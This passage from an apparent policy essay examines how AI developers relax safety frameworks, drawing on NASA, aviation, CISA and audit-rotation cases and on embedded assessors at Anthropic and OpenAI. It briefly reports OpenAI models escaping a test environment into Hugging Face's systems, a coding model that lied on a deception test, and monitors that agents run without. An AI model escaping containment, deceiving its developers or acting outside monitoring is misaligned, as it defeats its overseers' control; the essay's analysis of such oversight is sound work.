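None of these laws requires a developer to wait before acting on a relaxed rule. Under SB 53, a developer can loosen a threshold, release a model the same day and publish its reasons a month later. The developer is also the first to judge whether a change is material, much as a chemical plant decides what counts as a replacement in kind. For the smallest company that SB 53 covers in full, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

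SB 53 may even encourage vague explanations. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. But the law does not describe what a good justification contains. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft, the bill also set no particular standards for the safety plans themselves. A specific claim, such as "this raises the miss rate from 5% to 12%", could turn out to be false and expose the company to a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer will probably prefer "We updated our approach to reflect our evolving understanding", which carries almost no legal risk.

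Neither California nor the EU appears to have penalized a developer over a framework revision. The closest public dispute concerned compliance with an existing framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A written record of why OpenAI had adopted the requirement would have helped settle what the wording meant.

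### Two sets of documents

The legal duty to justify changes may not cover the documents that matter most. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to separate documents, and Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the policy on its transparency page. Each company therefore has one document for the law and another for its own commitments, which are often more ambitious. On a plain reading, California requires a developer to justify changes to the first document but not necessarily to the second.

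A court might see this differently if the legal document relies on the voluntary one. OpenAI's legal document does this in places, for example by referring readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. Anthropic also voluntarily explained its February 2026 revision at length, but its next management could choose not to explain such changes.

For the document it does cover, OpenAI promises to record changes in a changelog and to publish reasons for material updates within 30 days. Its legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are required. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", wording that does not give either body a veto. OpenAI also says that its risk tiers for manipulation, and most of those for loss of control, are exploratory and may change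 substantially. This warning is honest about the state of the science, but OpenAI could also use it to excuse a future revision.

OpenAI's framework has a better provision for individual models. Before OpenAI accepts the remaining risk from a model, it must document why the risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". NASA's permission to fly with eroded O-rings included no such conditions. But OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish its conditions, so outsiders may be unable to tell when one has been met.

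### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy covers changes in practice as well as changes in wording. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. Each report must cover safeguards that changed or lapsed, even temporarily, and how this affected the overall risk. It must also review changes to the company's safety roadmap and any missed goals. Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy. Reports come every three to six months, so readers may learn of a lapse long after it began.

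Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* was the first under this system. Its summary rated the risk of individuals or small groups using Anthropic's models to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed in support of this rating included filters that block dangerous answers and manual vetting of users exempt from the filters.

At that time, Anthropic had not itself vetted a large group of exempt users in this way. The August report disclosed the problem, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it in detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, many without any screening that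 could have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody saw what was getting through.

As an explanation, this is much better than most of what British companies offered. Anthropic gives the cause and the scale, and admits that the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere without its knowledge. It also corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low". The evidence that no harm resulted is less complete. An AI model searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises and 62 did not. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even if all 30 were harmless, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been harmful (at 95% confidence).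 Anthropic concedes in the report that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor, so the red-teaming conversations were the ones staff most needed to read in full.

Requiring written reasons for relaxations might not have prevented the lapse, because apparently nobody decided to leave 50,000 contractors unfiltered. Someone created an exemption for internal use, and it came to cover far more people than its name suggests. A written reason could have helped only if it had stated who the exemption was for and someone had later compared that with the list of users.

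In the August report, Anthropic also had to account for a deliberate change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold once covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which is harder to meet. In February the company judged that its best model could not yet give well-resourced groups any uplift (added ability) in making such weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, it reported that its models might give the relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

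The new wording may well be better, since the old phrase "significantly help" could apply even to a good textbook. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks it describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, but he wants a much higher bar when a pending event prompts the change, and he thinks developers should put up with some real drawbacks before changing a rule they have come to find silly. In justifying this revision, Anthropic should therefore say whether its models would have crossed the old threshold, and what it would have had to do if they had.

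Anthropic also lets outsiders test its reasoning. METR twice reviewed the section of the February report on automated research. For the second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared nonpublic evidence, including an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. The review covers changes that METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Rewriting the argument is a modest result, because Anthropic had already made the decisions it defended. METR's review of the August section on misalignment was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

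### A model justification

A short form can make an empty explanation easier to recognize. In one invented case, a developer's product team asks to turn off the biology filter for 2,000 contractors because the contractors can't rate answers it blocks.

| Field | Empty answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original caution | Standard filtering | The biology filter runs on all traffic, including contractors' |
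| Its reason | Safety | Unfiltered answers could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and vendors don't screen for such people |
| New evidence | No incidents in 12 months | A trial showed that only 40 contractors need unfiltered answers; the developer has now vetted all 40 itself |
| Expected added risk | Minimal | 40 vetted people without a filter, with every conversation logged; an estimated chance of serious misuse between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, with low confidence |
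| Condition for reversal | We will monitor the situation | The filter returns for everyone if logging fails, if a 41st person gains access, or if a new model replaces the one tested |

In this case, the form changed the decision. The team asked for 2,000 exemptions, but the restriction was originally about unscreened people, so the team had to find out who needed access and vet them, and it ended up with 40 exemptions.

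"No incidents in 12 months" deserves the most distrust as an answer, because the filter was on during those months and the record is no evidence of what would happen without it. Good test results can be equally uninformative if the tests have stopped measuring anything. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in its models' abilities. The third field should therefore contain a result that could have come out the other way.

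The team should complete the form before the decision, and a reviewer who can refuse the request should read it. The reviewer should copy the second field from the original approval, since an applicant writing from memory may recall only the part of the reason that the new evidence addresses. If nobody recorded a reason, the reviewer should note that on the form and send the request to a more senior reviewer, because nobody can show that a danger has passed without knowing what it was.

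## How can temporary exceptions be kept from becoming permanent?

A good reason for relaxing a safeguard in March may no longer hold in June. Organizations therefore grant many relaxations as temporary waivers, expecting to restore the original requirement later. Often they don't, because a waiver continues until someone acts to end it.

### A constraint that never stopped a launch

In July 1985, after inspectors found a Shuttle O-ring that had never sealed, NASA's Marshall center placed a formal launch constraint on the problem. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident quotes Marshall's 1980 definition of a launch constraint, under which a serious open problem blocked launches until engineers had fixed it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

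Lawrence Mulloy, who could waive the constraint himself, described an easier test. He took a constraint to mean presenting the latest data at the readiness review and checking that the damage was within NASA's experience and that the earlier analysis still held.

O-rings showed erosion or escaping gas on at least four of the six flights between the constraint and Challenger's last launch. Each recurrence was a reason to refuse the next waiver under Marshall's definition, but Mulloy's test treated it as further experience that justified one, and he waived the constraint every time.

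His superiors could not object because they did not know. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the Shuttle program's managers in Houston, but the Presidential Commission found that it had not done so. Marshall's monthly lists of open problems did not reach those managers either, because the only copy sent to Houston was addressed to an engineer in the flight control division.

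### 3,233 waivers

After NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted the program's standing waivers in its *Report Volume I* (2003). NASA's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards, including 4,222 in the classes where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Of those 4,222, 3,233 (77%) had waivers. More than 36% of these waivers (over 1,160) had gone ten years without a review.

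Many of these waivers were never temporary. NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, and some parts of a spacecraft can't have a backup. A waiver for such a part describes a lasting feature of the spacecraft, so it would be better to write it into the design standard by an open decision, with its own review date. Leaving it in the list makes the waivers that someone could still close harder to notice.

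The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that only the most expert users could work with the waiver section of NASA's problem database. An outside committee had warned in 1988 that NASA had few consistent criteria for waivers and that the recorded reasons for granting them seemed biased toward proving the design safe.

After the accident, NASA removed outdated waivers. According to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, the program's deputy manager, Wayne Hale, expected the shorter list to keep managers focused on "our real problems". It probably did, but removing outdated waivers does not make a spacecraft safer, so a drop in their number can be very weak evidence of improvement.

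### Rules that make a waiver end

Suppose an AI developer requires a monitoring program to check every action its coding agents take inside the company. One team asks to run its agents without the monitor because it keeps crashing on the team's new hardware.

An automatic expiry date makes an exception end by default. For example, a team might be allowed to run agents without a working monitor for 30 days, after which the agents stop unless the monitor is working or someone has approved a renewal. The developer should build the date into the system that grants access, because people can ignore a reminder email.

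Each renewal should need approval from someone more senior than the last approver. The head of infrastructure might approve the first 30 days, an executive the next 30, and a board committee any further extension. Senior people have less time and more to answer for, so asking them is unpleasant, and eventually fixing the monitor becomes easier than requesting another extension. A new approver is also less likely to be defending their own earlier decision, though experiments on escalation of commitment give only mixed support for this advantage.

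While the waiver lasts, a compensating measure replaces some of the lost protection. For example, the team's agents could lose internet access, and an engineer from another team could read a sample of their logs every day. If the daily reading stops, the waiver should end early.

An exception registry lists every open waiver with its owner, reason, compensating measure, expiry date and number of renewals. Reviewers can use it to see combinations that separate approvals would hide. For example, two other teams may have the same exemption, or someone else may have just allowed a team's unmonitored agents to edit the company's security code.

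A developer can cap the number of open waivers. Once it reaches the cap, it can't release the next model until someone closes a waiver. This gives the people who want the release a reason to help fix other teams' problems. A simple count gives trivial and serious waivers equal weight, so the most serious ones should count for more or have a lower cap of their own.

### How quickly waivers accumulate

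In a steady state, the average number of open waivers is the number granted per month multiplied by the average number of months each one lasts. With six new waivers a month lasting two months each, about 12 are open at any time. If none closes, 72 are open after a year.

| Six new waivers a month | Open after one year | Open after five years |
|---|---|---|
| All close after two months | 12 | 12 |
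| All close after four months | 24 | 24 |
| Five close after two months, one never closes | 22 | 70 |
| None closes | 72 | 360 |

In the third row, the organization closes five of every six waivers on time, yet after five years 60 of its 70 open waivers are permanent. The age of the oldest waivers is therefore more informative than the share closed on time.

The same arithmetic helps set a cap on open waivers. If waivers arrive at random and last two months, 15 or more will be open about 23% of the time, so a cap of 15 would often block a release for no good reason. Only about 2% of the time will 20 or more be open. But if waivers start lasting four months, the average number open rises to 24, and a cap of 20 will usually block releases. If nobody closes any waivers, that cap will start blocking releases in the fourth month.

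### Airliners with broken parts

Airlines fly with broken equipment every day, under rules that limit what may be broken and for how long. The manufacturer and the regulator agree on a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. In the United States, the FAA must approve the airline's list.

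The list puts each item in one of four repair categories. The days start to run on the day after someone records the fault.

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | A period stated for that item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

Many items also require compensating measures. If the thrust reverser on one engine fails, for example, mechanics typically lock it shut and the pilots plan their landings without it. The pilots can see the aircraft's record of open items before they fly, and the airline must consider whether several faults could interact. When the deadline passes, the aircraft may not carry passengers until mechanics repair the part.

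An American airline with the right authorization can extend category B and C deadlines itself, but not those in categories A and D, if it tells the FAA within 24 hours. European rules allow one extension, no longer than the original period, and only when events outside the airline's control prevented the repair. Public figures on how often airlines miss the deadlines are hard to find, so the case for these lists rests mainly on their design and on aviation's good safety record, which has many other causes.

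A repair deadline does not ensure that anyone has found the underlying fault. In August 2008, a heater on a Spanair jet in Madrid came on while the aircraft was on the ground, when it should have been off. Mechanics disconnected it, which the equipment list allowed as long as the flight avoided icy conditions. The pilots then tried to take off without extending the flaps, no alarm sounded, and 154 people died. Spain's accident investigators noted that one relay served both the heater and the takeoff alarm, though they could not prove that it had failed. If it had, disconnecting the heater removed a symptom and left the fault in place.

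### Deadlines for software flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In November 2021, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies, in Binding Operational Directive 22-01, to fix each flaw by a date given in the catalog. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix newly identified flaws and six months to fix those with identification numbers from before 2021, but CISA could shorten these periods in an emergency. An agency that can't apply a fix is supposed to take the product off its network.

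An agency doesn't set its own deadline for fixing a flaw and can't change the date. Anyone can look up the deadline, but outsiders can't see which agencies still have the flaw.

The deadlines have sped up fixes, but compliance is far from complete. CISA reported in 2023 that the share of cataloged flaws that federal agencies left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. Agencies fixed cataloged flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems that face the internet. Bitsight, a company that scans networks from outside, reported in 2024 that organizations overall left about 60% of the cataloged flaws unfixed past CISA's deadlines, though federal agencies did better than others.

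These figures don't isolate the effect of a binding deadline, because agencies also had CISA's technical help and everyone has a strong reason to fix a flaw that criminals are already using. CISA was also measuring the success of its own program.

### Error budgets

Software companies use a different kind of cap. A team that runs an online service sets a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, it may fail on 1,000 of them. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), written by Google engineers, includes a sample policy for when a service has used up its budget for the past four weeks. The team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

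The policy settles in advance an argument that would otherwise take place before every release. It also lists failures that need not stop the team's work, such as a company-wide network fault, and sends disputes about the calculation to the chief technology officer. The book does not report how often teams obey the freeze.

An AI developer could copy this for failures of its safeguards. If a monitor should check 99.9% of the actions that agents take, the developer could halt the release of new agents once more than 0.1% had gone unchecked over four weeks. The word "budget" is dangerous here because it suggests an allowance to use up. Google wants its teams to use what remains of their budgets to release faster, because a few failed requests do little harm. A safety team should not treat unmonitored actions that way, and no budget makes sense for an event that must never happen.

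| | Equipment lists | CISA's directive | Error budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 3, 10 or 120 days, or a period set for the item | Usually two weeks for a new flaw | Rolling four weeks |
| What happens at the limit | The aircraft stays on the ground | The product comes off the network | Releases stop |
| Who can relax it | The airline, within limits and with notice to the regulator | CISA | The chief technology officer, in a dispute |

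### Ways around the rules

An expiry date does little if reviewers renew almost everything. Suppose waivers expire every 90 days and reviewers renew 90% of them each time. After a year, 66% of the waivers are still open (0.9^4), and the average waiver lasts two and a half years. If reviewers renewed only half, 6% would still be open after a year. An organization should track its renewal rate and treat a rate near 100% as a sign that the reviews have become a formality, as Mulloy's reviews did.

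Splitting one problem into several can keep each part below the level that would alarm anyone. The Shuttle's launch constraint covered the booster's nozzle joint but not the joints between its segments, which used similar rings. The failure of a segment joint later destroyed Challenger. The omission was odd because NASA had officially stopped counting on a working backup ring in the segment joints in 1982, but still counted on one in the nozzle joint. Commissioner Sally Ride, an astronaut, suggested to Mulloy that the nozzle damage had discredited the analysis of that joint and should have cast doubt on the analysis of the segment joints. Mulloy answered that NASA had traced the nozzle failure to a weak leak check, which it had already strengthened on the segment joints.

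A recurring fault can also be recorded as a series of separate problems. Before an AirAsia jet crashed into the Java Sea in December 2014, killing 162 people, its rudder-limiting system had failed 23 times in 12 months, according to Indonesia's accident investigators. The cause was a cracked solder joint, and the intervals between failures were getting shorter. Maintenance staff often reset and tested the system, which let them close the entry, so each new failure looked like a new problem. The crew's response to the last failure led to the crash. When a fault returns, a registry should reopen the old entry with its original date.

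Pressure to shorten the list can make people close items without fixing them. Thiokol's December 1985 request to close the O-ring problem followed a call from Marshall to clear items that had been open for six months or more. On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system. Mulloy testified that this was an error, since he had decided to keep it open. But because the system showed no open constraint, the quality staff raised no warning at the final review, and no project manager signed a waiver for that flight. Any cap or age limit on open items creates the same temptation, so only someone outside the team should be able to close an item, and only after checking the repair.

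### When a rule turns out not to apply

A developer can easily avoid a waiver by deciding that the rule doesn't apply. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment before such models are used at large scale inside the company. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of going ahead without them.

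OpenAI had already given its answer in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. A spokesperson added that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

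The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. A table lists the dangers of each threshold in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The dangers column describes a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so the reason for the requirement does involve autonomy. But the requirement itself doesn't make autonomy a condition. Someone who wants to know what OpenAI must do would naturally read the safeguards column, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said on X that he saw nothing ambiguous. The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though OpenAI may well be right about what it originally intended.

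OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but took a lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason to withhold the safeguards. Yet OpenAI conceded in the same document that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.

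A time-limited waiver would have suited this case well. OpenAI had a plausible reason for delay, and its existing monitoring of the model's use inside the company was a compensating measure. It admitted that this monitoring checked actions only afterwards and would not have met the standard for the required safeguards. OpenAI could have recorded all this in a waiver that expired after 90 days, or when it developed a more capable model. Instead, it reinterpreted the rule, which gave it the same relaxation with no expiry date.

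In July 2026 two later OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently working on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, then said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The breach shows that within six months of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the assumption behind its exemption no longer fitted OpenAI's newest models. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex itself, which was a weaker model.

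California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the February release. The state's law, SB 53, may encourage developers to reinterpret a requirement rather than record an exception to it. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that openly records a departure could be admitting a violation that it could otherwise defend against by claiming the requirement never applied. A developer can avoid this problem by writing an exception procedure into its framework, so that a properly approved waiver counts as following the framework.

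Gallagher describes similar cases at two other developers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, which is accusing the companies, so this is one side's account. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. Google promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think system, which scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google first said that evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said it had carried out additional ones. The xAI case is clearer because the limit was a fixed number and xAI stated the exemption only after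 a model had exceeded it.

Strict rules partly cause this behavior. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. If the only choices are to obey a very burdensome rule or to find that it doesn't apply, people will look hard for reasons why it doesn't. A waiver gives them a third choice that leaves a record.

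### What AI developers disclose about exceptions

Anthropic's noncompliance policy mentions an exception form, which suggests that the company has some internal procedure for granting exceptions. That is more than most developers have revealed, but outsiders can't tell from it how many exceptions are open, how old they are or who renews them.

An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy also provided for compensating measures. If a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready. This is a sensible rule for an emergency, but the passage set no deadline for the interim period. Anthropic has since replaced that policy. Its current Risk Reports must cover safeguards that lapsed, so readers learn about some exceptions after the fact.

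No frontier developer appears to publish a registry of its open exceptions, a general rule that they expire, or a cap on their number that blocks a release. Some may have these internally. The exemption that left Anthropic's contractors without a biology filter for about 11 months suggests that any such system missed at least one important exception. If the exemption had been in a registry, a 90-day expiry would have forced someone to look at it three times in that period. But a registry that relied on people to file a form would have missed it, because nobody had knowingly granted an exemption that wide. The developer would need to build the registry by automatically searching its own systems for every account and platform on which a required safeguard is off, and then ask for the approval behind each one.

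Developers have a good reason not to publish the full list of exceptions, because it would show attackers where the gaps are. They could still publish the number of open exceptions, the age of the oldest, the share renewed more than once and the number that affect safeguards against the most severe risks. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company, could check those figures against the full registry.

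## Do rotating or outside reviewers see what insiders have stopped seeing?

A reviewer from elsewhere may notice drift because they have not grown used to a recurring fault. They also have less to lose by objecting if their pay and career don't depend on the launch. Some reviewers have only one of these advantages. An engineer who transfers from another department is new to the fault but still has the same employer, while a government inspector who has spent ten years at one plant is independent but may no longer notice the leaks. Rotating reviewers helps keep them from getting used to faults, and outside funding helps make them less dependent on the organization they review.

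### Changing the auditor

Financial auditing offers the best evidence on rotation, because the law requires it. An American listed company must replace the partner who leads its audit after five years, though it may keep the same audit firm indefinitely. In the European Union, listed companies and banks must normally change audit firms after ten years.

A new audit partner seems to find some errors that the last one missed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) examined Chinese records of the corrections that auditors required in companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a new partner's first year after a mandatory rotation. They were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year, probably because that partner knew a successor would soon read the files. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence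 and Ryans, 2017) found that companies discovered and announced more past errors after a new partner arrived, but found no detectable change in how often they made new ones.

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) is less encouraging. It uses data from the American audit regulator and finds no decline in audit quality as partners stayed longer with a client, and little sign that a new partner improved it.

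Changing the whole audit firm loses more knowledge. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work with a client, and found no increase when the firm had stayed a long time. But most of these companies had changed auditors by choice, and companies with something to hide may be more likely to switch. Italy largely avoids this problem because it has long required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new firms there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year. Despite this extra work, the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later.

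It is probably better to replace reviewers one at a time while their organization keeps its files and expertise. If a developer hosts six outside assessors who each serve 18 months, and one is replaced every three months, the team will always include someone who has served less than three months and someone who has served more than 15.

### Who pays the inspector

The best evidence on independence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). For about half of 473 plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to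 report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants began to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found signs of both mechanisms in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, which is a reason not to choose reviewers only because they are new.

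Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks on a schedule set in advance. This allows an unusually clean comparison, because both inspect the same banks and neither is newer to them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap was related to the local economy, which state regulators seemed to weigh more heavily. The study found no support for the popular theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them.

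Some regulators limit how long an inspector may stay at one plant or bank. The NRC stations resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant and moves them after at most seven years. Bank regulators usually rotate the lead examiners of large banks within about five years. Since 2004, federal law has also barred senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they examined for a year after leaving the regulator. Studies comparing inspections with and without tenure limits are hard to find, but two episodes suggest that the limits are too long to prevent familiarity by themselves.

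In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a lining less than half an inch thick still held the pressure. Filters had been clogging with rust for years. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force concluded that the agency had failed to connect warning signs its own staff knew about.

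After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed so much. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," meaning that colleagues stationed at banks had begun to take the banks' side. This is one person's impression, but if capture can happen that fast, a five-year limit is far too long to prevent it.

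### How Boeing came to check itself

The FAA has long relied on aircraft manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work, because it can't hire enough specialists. The FAA used to choose these employees, and they reported to its engineers. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. About 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system.

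The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing's representatives as the 737 MAX neared approval. According to the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, they handled 28 of 87 certification plans at first, and 79 of 91 by late 2016. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new flight software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. A US House committee reported in 2020 that several of Boeing's representatives knew of this test, and found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Boeing later let the software move the tail about four times as far, and some FAA staff who worked on the certification did not know about the change.

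In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding representatives reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained. They had the expertise and access that an outside reviewer usually lacks, but their careers depended on the company whose aircraft they were approving. Rotating them between Boeing departments would not have changed that. The FAA's own staff were independent but saw too little of the work.

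### Assessors inside AI developers

Outside evaluators used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator can't learn about those by sending questions to the model.

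*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on October 15, announced that Anthropic was giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the publication terms, under which Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

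Anthropic does not pay METR for this. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and gets its funding from individuals, charities and public bodies, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors with narrower tasks. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding success.

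| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six staff) | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
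| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions of the model, and records of its training and monitoring | Redactions and delays at OpenAI's request |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Analysis with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

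OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the program OpenAI announced falls well short of that. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

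The rule on conversations may do the most damage. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. At NASA, engineers lower down knew much of what the top officials needed to know. An OpenAI employee in a similar position might hesitate to take a worry to an assessor who has to tell the company. Apollo also explains, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can at least reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

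The ban on publishing results about internal models is also hard to reconcile with Apollo's argument for embedding outside reviewers, which is based on dangers that arise before release. But Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings, including those the public can't see, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce and covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant further access. Goodfire's position is more delicate. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks more like contract work. That seems right, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but the work may still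 be useful.

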